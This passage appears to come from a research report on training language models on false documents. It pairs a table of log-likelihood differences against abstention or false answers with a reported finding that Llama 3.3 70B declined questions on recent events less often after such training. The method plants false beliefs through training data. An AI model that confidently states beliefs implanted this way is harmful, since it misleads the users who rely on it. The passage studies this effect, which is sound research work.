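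| Log-likelihood difference | Preferred answer | Probability | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | Correct | 60% | Abstains |
| −1.5 | False | 82% | Gives the false answer |
| −4.5 | False | 99% | Gives the false answer |

Abstention can help when training documents conflict and neither answer clearly dominates. Raising the threshold to 90% would also stop the false answer at −1.5, but the model would withhold more correct answers and would still give the false answer at −4.5.

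Slocum and colleagues found direct evidence that training on false documents can make a model less cautious. They asked Llama 3.3 70B about events that took place after its training data ended. The original model declined to answer about 50% of the time because the events were too recent. After training on false documents about those events, it declined 20% of the time.
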